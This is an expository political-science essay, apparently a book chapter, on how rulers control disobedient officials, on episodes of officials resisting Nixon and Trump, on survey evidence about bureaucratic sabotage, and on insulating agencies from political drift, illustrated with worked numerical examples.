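The most obvious remedy for slack is to replace officials, as the Prussian government did with its old police chiefs after 1918. Rulers can also transfer officials, use informers, set up rival agencies, carry out mass purges, or promote anyone willing to do unpleasant work. Each remedy has drawbacks, usually expense, less competent officials or danger to the ruler, and he will accept greater drawbacks when disobedience threatens something he cares about. Slack can therefore leave citizens worse off if the ruler's reaction does more harm than the slack prevented.

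A crackdown on disobedient officials can quickly cancel what their slack saved citizens. If the earlier figures for a bad ruler cover one year, uniform slack at 60% compliance saves citizens 16 a year, or 48 over three years. If the ruler then frightens his officials into over-compliance, citizens lose 44 a year more than they would under plain obedience, so about thirteen months of the crackdown cancel the three years of savings.

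### Strangers, informers and rival agencies

A ruler can transfer officials before they make local friends. Kenya's presidents did this, though this did some harm to local services. Officials who move often also know less about the places they are supposed to control.

A ruler who leaves the official in place can send someone to watch him, but the official can bribe the watcher. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007) models this problem with a secret service that can conceal an official's failure but cannot invent one. If exposure would cost the official 50, he will pay up to 50 for silence, so the ruler has to offer the watcher more than 50 for each failure he reports. Outside the model, watchers can invent failures, and a large reward for each one encourages them to.

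Several agencies watching the same official are harder to bribe than one. If three agencies each have an independent 50% chance of reporting a failure, the chance that at least one reports it is 87.5%, but this falls to zero if their local chiefs agree to keep quiet. Egorov and colleagues note that some dictators, including Mobutu in Zaire and Marcos in the Philippines, set security services to spy on one another. This made collusion with officials less likely, but it cost money, caused delays and increased the risk that information would leak to the public.

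The ruler also has to worry about whether the watchers themselves will obey. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski examined rulers' dependence on their security agencies. Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, cite that work for the claims that a secret police force that refuses orders commonly brings down the ruler, and that even parallel security forces often struggle to control the secret police because it works in secret and with great autonomy. Its members are also experts at detecting surveillance.

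Security agents can use their position to enrich themselves, which a ruler may tolerate, or to gain a say in how he governs, which is more dangerous for him. He has replaced slack among many weak officials with possible slack in one strong agency. That may suit him in ordinary years, but his survival then depends on a small group he cannot easily check.

### Loyal but less able

Rulers can reduce this danger by appointing people less capable of betraying them. Gehlbach, a political scientist working on a related model, credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Their 2011 article, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, describes rulers who fear that clever officials will use their skills to overthrow them.

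Suppose an able security chief catches 90% of plots but has a 10% chance of betraying the ruler in any year, while a dull chief catches 60% and has a 1% chance of betrayal. If the chance of an outside plot is 20% a year, the ruler's total risk is roughly 12% with the able chief (2% from plots that succeed and 10% from betrayal) and 9% with the dull one (8% and 1%). If the chance of a plot rises above 30%, the able chief becomes the safer choice. A ruler should therefore prefer the dull chief when the able one's added risk of betrayal is greater than the risk he removes by catching more plots.

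Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives a different reason. In his model, a subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and also decides how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival. As Scharpf and Gläßel summarise the argument, able officials expect any new ruler to need them, so they stay passive when the present one is in danger. An official who would keep 80% of his position's value under a new government loses only 20% if the ruler falls. He has much less reason to defend the ruler than an official who would lose 90%.

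Both models are hard to test because nobody can observe an official's loyalty until it matters. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev offered a competing account in 2015, arguing that rulers always have an incentive to hire skilled guardians and should control them by limiting their resources. If rulers do choose loyal mediocrities, officials will resist fewer orders but bungle more of them. This helps citizens when abuse takes skill, such as tracing a hidden family through old records, but harms them when competence would have kept the abuse narrow. Police who cannot find the conspirators, for example, may arrest everyone on the street.

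### Officers with something to prove

Some officials carry out abusive orders because it is their best chance of promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel studied this among Argentine army officers during the country's last dictatorship. The army's Intelligence Battalion 601 directed the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. Of the 4,287 officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 served in the battalion. The researchers compared these 152 with the rest.

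The Argentine army promoted largely on merit and retired officers whom it repeatedly passed over. Class rank at the academy strongly predicted how far an officer would rise, so those near the bottom knew early that their careers were in trouble. Scharpf and Gläßel estimated that an average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in Battalion 601 if he graduated top of his class and a 9% chance if he graduated last. The margins of error are wide, at 2% to 4% for the top graduate and 5% to 14% for the last.

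Officers who served in the battalion stayed in the army about 16 months longer than others with similar class ranks from the same years, and they retired at higher ranks. Inside the battalion, class rank no longer predicted promotion. Commanders tended to put the weaker graduates into Central Reunión, the department that infiltrated organisations and kidnapped people.

In the small model of supervision, a promotion works like a bonus for obeying. The official who obeyed only when the risk of detection reached 60% would need no supervision if obedience brought him a promotion worth 30, because the promotion would fully offset the burden of carrying out the order. A star graduate who will rise anyway gains nothing from the offer and still needs a 60% risk of detection. The ruler can therefore secure obedience most easily from the people with the worst prospects, without knowing what they believe.

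Class rank explains only a small part of who joined, and more than nine in ten of even the weakest graduates did not. Officers could request a posting to the battalion, but the general staff decided, so the results reflect both who volunteered and whom the army wanted. The records show who served and where, not how zealously each man worked. Still, a ruler needs only a few willing officers for such a unit. Scharpf and Gläßel conclude that a merit-based service can help a government turn autocratic without much resistance, because officers with poor prospects do the work while their more successful colleagues stand by.

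This complicates the hope that fear of later trials will restrain officials. The risk of prison should first deter officials with good careers to lose. The least able officials may still take that risk, and Scharpf and Gläßel warn that civilians could then suffer more, because poorly qualified agents are worse at distinguishing the regime's enemies from everyone else. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that Scharpf sees similar career pressures today in the FBI and in ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, citing staff cuts and new recruitment schemes. This is his interpretation of current events, not a finding from the Argentine data.

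### What a purge can and cannot find out

*Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) models a ruler who has too many officials to judge one by one. Some share his aims and others only want the privileges of office. He cannot see their beliefs or their effort, only whether each met his target. After seeing the results, he purges some officials and replaces them. Those purged lose their privileges and suffer a further punishment, which he can make mild or severe.

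Suppose a ruler has 900 officials, of whom 300 are true supporters and 600 are opportunists. He purges everyone who misses a target and recruits replacements, a third of whom are supporters. If the punishment is mild, 40% of supporters and 10% of opportunists meet the target. If it is severe, everyone works harder, and the rates rise to 90% and 60%.

| | Mild punishment | Severe punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
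| Officials who meet the target | 180 | 630 |
| Supporters among those who succeed | 67% | 43% |
| Officials purged | 720 | 270 |
| Supporters in the service afterwards | 40% | 40% |

The severe punishment produces three and a half times as many successes as the mild one but leaves the ruler with no more supporters, because frightened opportunists now perform well enough to pass as supporters. In the full model, more violence always increases effort, but it improves the selection of officials only while violence is low and some officials who fail keep their posts.

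If better recruits are available, meeting the target may no longer protect an official. Suppose two-thirds of the replacements are supporters. Under the mild punishment, two-thirds of successful officials are also supporters, so the ruler gains nothing by replacing them. Under the severe punishment, only 43% of successful officials are supporters, so he has a reason to purge people who did what he asked. Officials then have less reason to meet the target, so each further increase in violence produces less additional effort.

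Montagnes and Wolton think Stalin's purges in the 1930s fit this second pattern and Mao's in the 1950s fit the milder one. They report that the Soviet purges removed between 5% and 22% of party members, and that the less violent Chinese campaigns removed between 9% and 23%. These figures agree with their prediction that a more violent purge need not be larger, but a handful of campaigns in two countries is too little evidence to rule out other explanations.

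A purge can leave a ruler with worse officials. In *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath model an anti-corruption campaign in which the ruler can detect theft so easily that nobody steals while it lasts. The purge increases the proportion of corrupt officials in this case, because honest and corrupt officials behave alike during the campaign, and the corrupt may well work harder to keep posts they expect to profit from later. *The accountability dilemma in mass purges* (2026) adds that large anti-corruption campaigns have often made the bureaucracy less efficient, as in China and Vietnam.

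### Soviet cliques and the Terror

The Soviet Union in the 1930s shows what can happen when officials protect themselves well and the ruler notices. Moscow set targets for grain, coal and steel that many regions could not meet. Montagnes and Wolton cite the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, who observed that any failure at work automatically became a political matter. Reporting a shortfall could end a regional party secretary's career, so he reported success instead. To do that, he needed the support of the factory directors, the prosecutor, the newspaper editor and the local police chief. They usually agreed because they had failures of their own to hide.

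Russians called these groups family circles. They defeated the system of several independent watchers because the people Moscow relied on to report one another had agreed not to. They were also a poor safeguard for the population. A secretary who inflated the harvest figures protected himself, but the state could then demand grain that the villages did not have. Local leaders also used their control of the police and the newspaper to silence people who complained about them.

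In March 1937 Stalin complained to the party's Central Committee that the party chief of Kazakhstan had brought thirty or forty of his own people with him from earlier posts. Followers like these, he said, gave a local leader some independence from both the people around him and Moscow. The leadership encouraged ordinary party members to denounce their superiors and sent emissaries to dismiss and arrest regional leaders. Once the police had arrested one member of such a circle, the others had a strong reason to denounce their friends before their friends denounced them.

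The violence then spread far beyond officials. In July 1937 the political police, the NKVD, ordered a mass operation against former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), criminals and other supposed enemies. The order set each region one quota for executions and another for the camps, and allowed local police chiefs to request higher quotas. Many did so repeatedly, and Moscow approved most requests. By November 1938, when the operation ended, the police had shot several times as many people as the original quotas allowed.

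For months Moscow had treated local calm as evidence of a cover-up, so a police chief had good reason to exceed his arrest quota. If he reported that he had run out of enemies, he could look like another member of a "family circle", a group of local officials who protected one another. Making many arrests did not guarantee his safety either. Stalin once said that saboteurs disguised themselves by over-fulfilling the plan, and the police later arrested many of the chiefs who had asked for larger quotas.

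Slack was one cause of the Terror, though it may not have been the main one. Stalin also feared that a war was coming and that hidden enemies would help the invader. Historians disagree about how much of the pressure for mass arrests came from the regions. Most victims of the July order had never belonged to a clique or concealed a failure, and they had rarely benefited from slack. But the cliques had taught the leadership to distrust every reassuring report, and the campaign against the cliques removed or terrified the local officials who might have limited the killing.

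### Newspapers as inspectors

A ruler can also let outsiders watch his officials. In November 2002, local authorities in China learned of a new disease, later named SARS. Egorov and colleagues, drawing on a study by Tony Saich, report that the authorities took no real action until at least the end of March 2003. When the World Health Organization issued a global warning on 15 March, the Propaganda Department forbade the Chinese media to report it. Hospitals in Beijing hid patients or moved them elsewhere during visits by the organisation's staff. With a free press, the central government could have learned months earlier what its officials were concealing, but everyone else would have learned it too.

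In a model that Egorov and colleagues published in revised form in 2009, a policy succeeds only if the ruler has picked the right one and officials work to carry it out. The ruler sees the country's total output but not what each official did. To reward good work, he needs reports from either a secret service, which officials can bribe, or a free press, which has too many outlets to bribe. But when the press reports failure, citizens learn that the ruler may be incompetent and that others know it too, so they can rise against him together. If the press is censored, a person who has become poorer cannot tell whether the policy failed or she was unlucky.

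Suppose a free press improves administration enough to bring the ruler 10 more a year, but adds four percentage points to his annual risk of losing power, and he values his position at ten years' income. If he receives 20 a year in taxes, his position is worth 200 and the added risk means an expected loss of 8 a year, so he gains by allowing the press. If he also receives 30 a year from oil, his position is worth 500 and the expected loss rises to 20, so he censors the press. With these figures, he tolerates a free press only while his income is below 25. Oil makes the difference because the income from it does not depend on how well officials work.

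Egorov and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing measures of press freedom with countries' oil reserves and production. Countries with more oil had less press freedom, and the pattern held when they compared each country with itself over time. They estimated that a 10% increase in reserves lowers press freedom by 0.4 points on a scale of about 100, so doubling the reserves would lower it by roughly 3 points. The relationship was strongest in the least democratic countries and absent in mature democracies.

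Oil could also reduce press freedom because a rich ruler can buy off citizens who would otherwise demand it. Egorov and colleagues found that the result held after controlling for national income, the size of government and inequality. They also found that freer media was associated with a better bureaucracy. These results fit the theory, but they do not show why rulers allowed freer media. A poor ruler might tolerate newspapers because foreign lenders insist on them, or because he cannot afford a thorough censor.

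The paper suggests that the same trade-off applies to local elections and independent associations, which also gather complaints that officials would prefer to keep quiet. Petitions, like those the Spanish Crown received from the Americas, are less dangerous for a ruler because he can read them in private and learn about a bad official without the petitioners learning how many other people are angry.

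### If the ruler could watch officials himself

In this model, a secret service that nobody could bribe would remove most of a ruler's reason to tolerate a free press. Suppose such a monitor, perhaps an automated one, supplies 8 of the 10 that the press used to bring him. The press still adds four points to his risk of losing power, so he will now tolerate it only if his income is below 5 a year, down from 25. Rulers without oil would then censor for the same reason that oil-rich rulers already do.

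The press would still be of some use to a ruler if his monitoring system missed things that journalists notice. Such a system records only what its designers thought to record, and it often depends on data that officials enter. A hospital that moves patients before an inspection can also leave them out of a database. Nobody in Beijing could have asked for the number of SARS cases before somebody reported that the disease existed. A ruler who expects surprises therefore has a reason to keep some newspapers, although he might try to confine them to local scandals.

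Better information could also make a ruler less violent towards his own staff. Stalin's police punished successful and unsuccessful officials alike, partly because Moscow could not tell which successes were real. A ruler who can see what each official did can punish fewer of them and still frighten the rest, and officials who report no enemies in their district do not have to arrest innocent people to be believed. But he could also identify the officials who quietly ignored an abusive order as easily as those who stole grain.

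The people who run a private monitoring system can hide or invent its findings, so the ruler still depends on a few agents, as he did with his secret police. Citizens would lose more than the ruler if it replaced newspapers, because a newspaper that exposed a negligent governor also told its readers when the ruler's own policy had failed, while a private system reports only to him.

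## Have officials restrained elected leaders, and should they?

An elected leader cannot send officials to a camp for disobeying him or missing a target, as Stalin did. An American president can dismiss the people he appointed, but the law protects most other federal employees. Slack should therefore survive more easily under elected leaders than under tyrants. It is also harder to defend, because the leader can say that voters chose him but not his officials.

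### The list in the commissioner's safe

In 1971 Randolph Thrower, who ran the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), asked to see President Richard Nixon to warn him that White House staff were pressing the agency to audit anti-war leaders, civil rights activists, journalists and Democratic members of Congress. According to Government Executive (2014), Thrower never got his meeting and lost his job. Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997) describes a tape on which Nixon said he wanted a commissioner who would go after his enemies and not his friends.

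The job went to Johnnie Walters, who later said he had not known of these expectations. On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the presidential election, the White House counsel, John Dean, gave him a list of people to investigate. The list had 575 names, according to The Herald, an Indiana newspaper, and included staff and contributors of George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent. Walters told Dean that acting on it would be "disastrous". He took it to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who looked at it briefly and told him to do nothing, according to an affidavit by Walters quoted in Time's *More Evidence*. Walters locked the list in a safe. Within four days of giving Walters the list, Dean complained to Nixon that Walters had been a disappointment, according to Tax Notes. Dean kept pressing, but Walters and Shultz still refused to order the audits. Walters gave the list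 to congressional investigators in 1973.

The White House had more success elsewhere in the agency. Time reports that Dean and other aides repeatedly went around the reluctant commissioners and got tax information from an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree. Another assistant commissioner, Donald Bacon, supplied a confidential report on the brother of George Wallace, a rival for the presidency, and someone in the White House leaked it to a columnist. The head of the congressional staff inquiry was less confident about how the IRS had responded to suggestions that it go easy on seven of the president's friends. Officials can do that kind of favour simply by not acting, so bureaucratic slack can help a president protect his friends even when it hinders him from attacking his enemies.

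Dean blamed the agency's structure. According to Tax Notes, he complained in a memorandum that a 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the political posts in the IRS, so the White House could not fill the agency with supporters. But Nixon himself had appointed Thrower, Walters and Shultz. If Dean described the agency correctly, the two assistant commissioners who supplied tax information held career posts.

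### The orders Trump's aides did not carry out

Special counsel Robert Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. election and President Donald Trump's attempts to influence that inquiry. He reported in 2019 that these attempts had mostly failed, largely because the people around the president "declined to carry out orders or accede to his requests".

Some of them refused fairly openly. In June 2017 Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have Mueller removed. McGahn did not pass on the order and prepared to resign, though he did not tell the president. When newspapers reported this in January 2018, Trump wanted McGahn to write a letter denying it, and an aide warned McGahn that he might be fired if he didn't. McGahn refused, saying it would look terrible if the president fired him for that.

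Others quietly failed to carry out their orders. Trump asked Corey Lewandowski, his former campaign manager, to tell Attorney General Jeff Sessions to limit the inquiry to future elections. A month later Lewandowski assured Trump that he would deliver the message soon, but he gave it to Rick Dearborn, a White House official, who felt uncomfortable and never delivered it. Trump also told his chief of staff, Reince Priebus, to get Sessions to resign. Priebus agreed but did not intend to do it. He persuaded Trump to wait a day or two, and by the end of the weekend Trump had dropped the demand.

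WHYY's *Meet the people in Trump's orbit who the Mueller report says ignored his orders* lists ten people. Eight were political appointees, including the FBI director, James Comey, whom Barack Obama had appointed. Lewandowski had no government job. The only career official was Comey's deputy, Andrew McCabe, and his entry does not describe him refusing an order. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Time after time, Trump's team refused to follow his orders* (2019) described the obstacle as a wall built by the president's own appointees.

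This count shows that the popular picture of a hidden civil service thwarting the president fits these cases badly. It is not evidence that appointees are braver than career staff, because a president gives his most sensitive orders to people he knows, and if they stop an order, nobody further down has to decide whether to obey it.

Advisers rarely challenged Trump and often did his bidding willingly, but some refused when he pushed them towards outright crimes, according to Anchorage Daily News' *President was protected by aides' refusal to carry out orders* (2019). They may have refused out of conscience, or out of fear, since prosecutors were already investigating and an aide who helped to obstruct them could expect to become a suspect. Dragu and Polborn's model predicts the same pattern. Mueller was also looking for obstruction of justice, so his report covers the orders most likely to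 be illegal and cannot show how many ordinary orders the same people neglected.

Refusing Trump did not protect Comey or Sessions either. Trump fired Comey, which led to Mueller's appointment, and replaced Sessions the day after the 2018 congressional elections.

### What officials say they would do

Famous cases reveal little about how common resistance is. In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) surveyed Brazilian federal officials in 2017, under President Michel Temer. Temer had come to power through the impeachment of his elected predecessor and had apparently been recorded engaging in bribery, and his approval had fallen to 3% in some polls. The researchers chose this period because few people could object that officials who resisted him were thwarting voters. They asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy that the officials were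 convinced could seriously harm society.

| What the official would do | Share answering "often" or "always or almost always" |
| --- | --- |
| Try to persuade management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to persuade colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Quit | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately try to disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately look for ways to undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

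About 12% would often use all four private methods, and 7.5% would rarely or never do any of the six things.

Officials with a stronger commitment to public service were more willing to resist in every way, especially by arguing openly. On scales from 0 to 4, one extra point of commitment went with 0.7 points more willingness to argue, 0.5 to quit and 0.2 to sabotage. Managers were less inclined than their staff to sabotage and more inclined to argue or quit, which fits McGahn's behaviour. Officials who were closely supervised or thought they would be easy to dismiss were less willing to sabotage, as the small model of detection predicts, but no less willing to argue or quit.

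A committed civil service may therefore restrain a bad leader only for a while. On one summary measure, 11% of those who would quit were also willing to sabotage, compared with 3% of those who would stay. In a service of 1,000 people with these proportions, about 337 would quit, including 37 of the 57 willing to sabotage, so the leader would lose a third of his staff but almost two-thirds of the potential saboteurs.

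Other experiments dealt specifically with democracy. *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (João Guedes-Neto and Guy Peters, 2021) found Brazilian officials willing to shirk and sabotage when they believed a policy restricted rights such as press freedom. *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (Guedes-Neto and Peters, 2025) extended the research to 942 officials in Brazil, Britain and the United States. Brazilians were the most willing to resist and Americans the least.

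Officials may lie if asked directly about sabotage, so researchers can use a list experiment instead. Half of the respondents see a list of, for example, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would delay an undemocratic order". If the two averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has individually admitted to it. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) used two such experiments with 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys under a far-right president. They found that willingness to shirk was widespread and willingness to sabotage somewhat less so. Attorneys who were not political appointees and who saw their role as autonomous were the most inclined to sabotage.

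Colleagues also affect whether officials resist. *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures* reports an experiment in which 2,481 Brazilian officials each judged about six hypothetical situations that varied in the support available. Backing from peers and professional associations, and a credible channel for raising objections, made officials more willing to resist openly. Disagreement among peers made officials less willing to resist silently. A leader who could isolate objectors from one another would therefore face less open and silent resistance.

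### How well do intentions predict conduct?

All of these percentages describe what people say they would do. Schuster and colleagues note that intentions often predict behaviour, but their evidence comes from earlier studies of quitting, which found that people who intend to leave a job are more likely to leave it, though not all do. Schuster and colleagues have no such evidence for sabotage. Worden found that police officers' attitudes explained their conduct poorly, which is another reason for caution.

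The survey by Schuster and colleagues could overstate or understate resistance. Most people like to think they would resist a harmful order, and it is easy to say so. But the survey was run together with Brazil's planning ministry, which may have discouraged officials from admitting they would resist. Of the 26,616 officials invited, 15% responded and 1,695 completed both of the main sets of questions. If committed officials were more likely to answer, the figures overstate resistance in the service as a whole. The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the totals.

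The sociologists Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan drew on 127 interviews, conducted during Trump's first term, with current and former career officials in the middle and upper ranks of the American civil service, according to Hamilton College. Many of these officials felt torn between loyalties. *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency Under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025) lists among these the law, the Constitution, their profession, their colleagues, the public and the president. Kucinskas's later book, *The Loyalty Trap*, describes some covert resistance but only "a few bold acts of moral courage", according to The Living Library's summary. She argues that the habits of a neutral civil service keep government stable in normal times but prepare officials poorly for a president like Trump.

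Those officials worked in the most contested agencies, where people had more reason than usual to resist, so the scarcity of bold acts there is stronger evidence that such acts are rare. It also suggests that surveys in which a quarter or more of officials say they would often sabotage a harmful policy overstate how often they do it. However, the two kinds of evidence come from different countries, and officials have good reason to hide covert resistance from an interviewer.

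### Leaving instead of resisting

Kucinskas worried that the American government would be more vulnerable under a more competent autocratic leader, and Hamilton College notes that Trump returned to office in 2025 with more experience. Quiet resistance in his second term may take years to become known, while resignations are visible immediately.

In February 2025 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in New York to drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, whom the administration had made acting head of the office weeks earlier, refused in writing and resigned, and several other prosecutors also resigned. The department then found lawyers who would sign the request to dismiss the case. In April a judge dismissed it permanently, although the government had asked to keep the option of bringing the charges back. The resignations alerted the public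 but did not save the prosecution, whereas Lewandowski's evasions in 2017 stopped the message without the public learning of it at the time.

Other departures are harder to interpret. In *Civil servant exodus*, Kucinskas and Zylan write that the officials they had interviewed in the first term described their work as a calling. People like that may leave because they reject an order, but in January 2025 the government also offered most federal employees pay until the end of September if they agreed to resign. Many others feared dismissal, and senior staff had the added worry of Schedule Policy/Career, a job category from which the president can remove people more easily. The total number of departures is therefore a poor measure of how many people left on principle. If the Brazilian pattern holds in Washington, though, those who did were disproportionately people who would have resisted had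 they stayed.

### Who elected the officials?

The democratic objection to officials restraining elected leaders is that elections should decide what a government does. If officials carry out only the orders they approve of, they, rather than the leaders voters chose, decide which policies take effect. That is a good reason to train civil servants to carry out their elected superiors' choices neutrally, as Bauer (2023) notes governments do in *Administrative responses to democratic backsliding*.

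The problem is worse if officials' politics differ from the voters'. Dean complained that holdovers, many of them Democrats, dominated the IRS. He was not a neutral witness, but there is no particular reason to expect people who choose government careers and pass the entrance exams to vote like the rest of the country. Suppose that officials who dislike a programme carry out half of it and the others carry out all of it. If 60% of them dislike one party's programme and 20% dislike the other's, the first party gets 70% of what it promised and the second gets 90%. The first party's voters then get less from each win, even if both parties win equally often.

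Officials can also use every method in the Brazilian survey against a good and lawful policy. The survey asked about a policy that officials were "convinced" was against the public interest, and officials can believe that about a carbon tax, a border wall or a school merger. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that officials who put their own values above those of elected leaders may undermine democracy. The Prussian police chiefs who apparently went easy on the Weimar Republic's enemies probably thought they were serving their country. In April 2018 Trump passed on complaints that the Justice Department was "slow walking" documents to a congressional committee. Congress had trouble telling whether the department was stalling or only checking the papers, just as Trump had trouble telling whether Lewandowski was stalling.

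When officials secretly fail to carry out a leader's worst orders, they can make him look more moderate than he is and help him get re-elected. Walters put the list in his safe in September 1972, and Nixon won a second term in a landslide that November. The people on the list were better off, but voters did not know what their president had asked for.

### Obedience to the law

Defenders of the officials reply that officials must obey the law before the leader. Elected legislatures made the law, so an official who upholds it is not putting his own wishes above the voters'. American federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. On this view, Walters followed the instructions that the voters' representatives had given the IRS, and Nixon departed from them. The objection is also weaker against someone like McGahn, whom Trump chose himself, than against a holdover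 from the other party.

The reply works well when the law is clear, but the law is often unclear. Trump's lawyers argued that a president cannot obstruct justice by using his constitutional power to close an investigation or dismiss the FBI director. Mueller disagreed, but acknowledged that neither the courts nor the Justice Department had settled the question. The president's power to dismiss officials was also disputed in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the leadership of an independent agency. An official who refuses an order when the law is unsettled is acting on his own reading of it. The reply also does not justify holding back when an abusive order is lawful, or when the leader has a majority that can make it lawful.

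Even a clear law justifies refusal more readily than deception. An official who thinks an order is illegal can say so, as Walters did to Dean. Priebus instead told Trump that he would carry out an order he meant to evade. His defenders could answer, probably correctly, that an outright refusal might only have led Trump to ask somebody more willing. But an official who wants to block a lawful tax reform could use the same argument.

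### When the next election is at stake

The other main reply is that winning one election does not entitle a leader to escape the next. Kaufman (2025) describes how democracies can gradually slide back into competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections continue but the government tilts them in its own favour. Voters can reverse a bad tax policy at the next election, but they may not be able to reverse the harassment of the opposition's donors or the closure of critical newspapers, because those measures make it harder to vote the government out. Nixon's list is a strong example because it named his opponent's staff and contributors during the campaign. Officials who block such an order protect voters' ability to choose their government.

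This reply applies only to orders that threaten fair elections and the freedoms they depend on. A leader can deport more people, cut benefits or start a foolish war while leaving the opposition free to campaign, and an official who sabotages those policies cannot claim to be protecting the next election.

It also demands good judgement from officials. In a longer summary of his argument, Bauer says that officials lack guidance for situations in which obeying their government may make them accomplices in damaging democracy. The steps that damage democracy often look routine, such as a new audit priority or a change in broadcasting rules. Suppose that 5 of every 100 disputed orders threaten elections, and that officials block 80% of these but also mistakenly block 10% of the other 95. They then stop 4 dangerous orders and 9.5 legitimate ones on average, so about 70% of the orders they block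 are legitimate. If each legitimate order would have brought the same benefit, the resistance is worthwhile only if a dangerous order does at least about 2.4 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good.

An attack on elections could easily be that harmful, so a fairly high rate of mistakes may be tolerable. But the rate depends on how much officials trust the leader. If they distrust him enough to block 30% of his legitimate orders, they stop 28.5 legitimate orders along with the same 4 dangerous ones. Their resistance is then worthwhile only if a dangerous order does more than seven times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. When officials refuse an order openly, courts, legislators and voters can correct their mistakes, but nobody can check whether officials were right if they resist in secret.

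## Can agencies be protected in advance from future rulers?

Lawmakers can arrange resistance openly and in advance, rather than leave officials to resist in secret, by writing rules that make an agency hard for later politicians to redirect. Political scientists call this insulation. The rules may cover how officials get and lose their jobs, who reviews the agency's budget, or what steps it must take before it acts. Brandeis defended this kind of deliberate friction in his 1926 dissent. But officials whom a future president cannot control may also stop following the lawmakers who created the agency.

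### How an agency drifts

The standard account of why lawmakers need such rules comes from McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989). To illustrate the reasoning, suppose a policy, such as how strictly the government regulates factory smoke, is a point on a line from 0 to 100. The House of Representatives wants 30, the Senate wants 50 and the president wants 60. All three must agree before a bill becomes law, and they settle on 45. They then give the work to an agency whose head wants 70.

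The head cannot keep policy at 70, because all three would prefer 60 and would pass a new law to get it. He can, however, move policy to 60. The House and Senate would like to return to 45, but the president now has exactly what he wants and vetoes any change. (The example ignores Congress's power to override a veto with a two-thirds vote.) This 15-point shift is called bureaucratic drift. A head who wanted 10 could similarly move policy down to 30, because the House would then block any reversal.

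Lawmakers who expect drift may refuse to pass the law. Suppose policy stood at 5 before the law. All three would be better off at 45. But if the House expects the agency to end up at 60, it votes against the bill, because 60 is 30 points from its ideal and 5 is only 25 points away. The president can promise to hold the agency to 45, but he would gain by breaking the promise.

McCubbins and colleagues see an agency's structure and procedures as a way to make such promises believable. Congress can require the agency to announce a proposed rule, collect evidence, hear objections and explain its decision. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, from an online collection of students' notes, quotes an earlier article in which the three argue that these steps bring out politically useful information and shift some of the burden of enforcement from politicians to constituents and the courts. A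 factory owner who dislikes a move to 60 will read the proposal, hire a lawyer and sue, so members of Congress do not have to watch the agency themselves.

The lawsuit matters because a judge can restore 45 without the president's signature. Suppose the agency head gains 15 if he moves policy to 60 and the rule survives, but he loses 10 defending it, and a court overturns it half the time. His expected gain is 7.5, less than the 10 he would lose, so he leaves policy at 45. This works only if the law is specific enough for a judge to tell that it means 45. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave judges a larger role, ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

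Agencies can also drift by doing too little. Gersen (2011) notes in *Designing Agencies* that the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it had authority to regulate tobacco, and that the Environmental Protection Agency denied that it could regulate greenhouse gases. Such inaction is harder to challenge because there may be no new rule to contest in court.

### When the next president wants 90

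In a 1989 comment on the article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed to a second danger, coalitional drift, which begins when the politicians who made the bargain leave office. Suppose the House and Senate still want 30 and 50, but a new president wants 90. If he can dismiss the agency head at will, he appoints someone who will move policy to 90, then vetoes any law that would move it back. If the law protects the current head, who wants 70, policy moves only to 70.

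The table shows where policy ends up under four possible presidents, assuming that an agency head who can lose his job does exactly what the president wants.

| What the president wants | Policy under a removable head | Policy under a protected head who wants 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 45 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 70 |

Protecting an agency's head from removal keeps policy between 50 and 70, whereas policy could range from 20 to 90 under a removable head. But a president who wanted to honour the original bargain could keep a removable head at 45, while he could not stop a protected head from moving policy to 50. Protection against coalitional drift therefore permits more bureaucratic drift. If the next president will want either 45 or 90, lawmakers who want policy to stay close to 45 should protect the head only if they think the chance of a president who wants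 90 is more than 20%.

The legal scholar Jonathan Macey thought careful design could reduce both kinds of drift. In the example, Congress could write a law so precise that judges would enforce 45 against both the agency head and the president. But a precise law also stops the agency from adjusting when the facts change. Macey also doubted that slow procedures help, because delay gives later politicians and interest groups more time to insert their own preferences.

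Protected officials eventually leave, and the president usually chooses their successors. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast on the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms. Presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the board through ordinary appointments.

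### Built to be hard to steer

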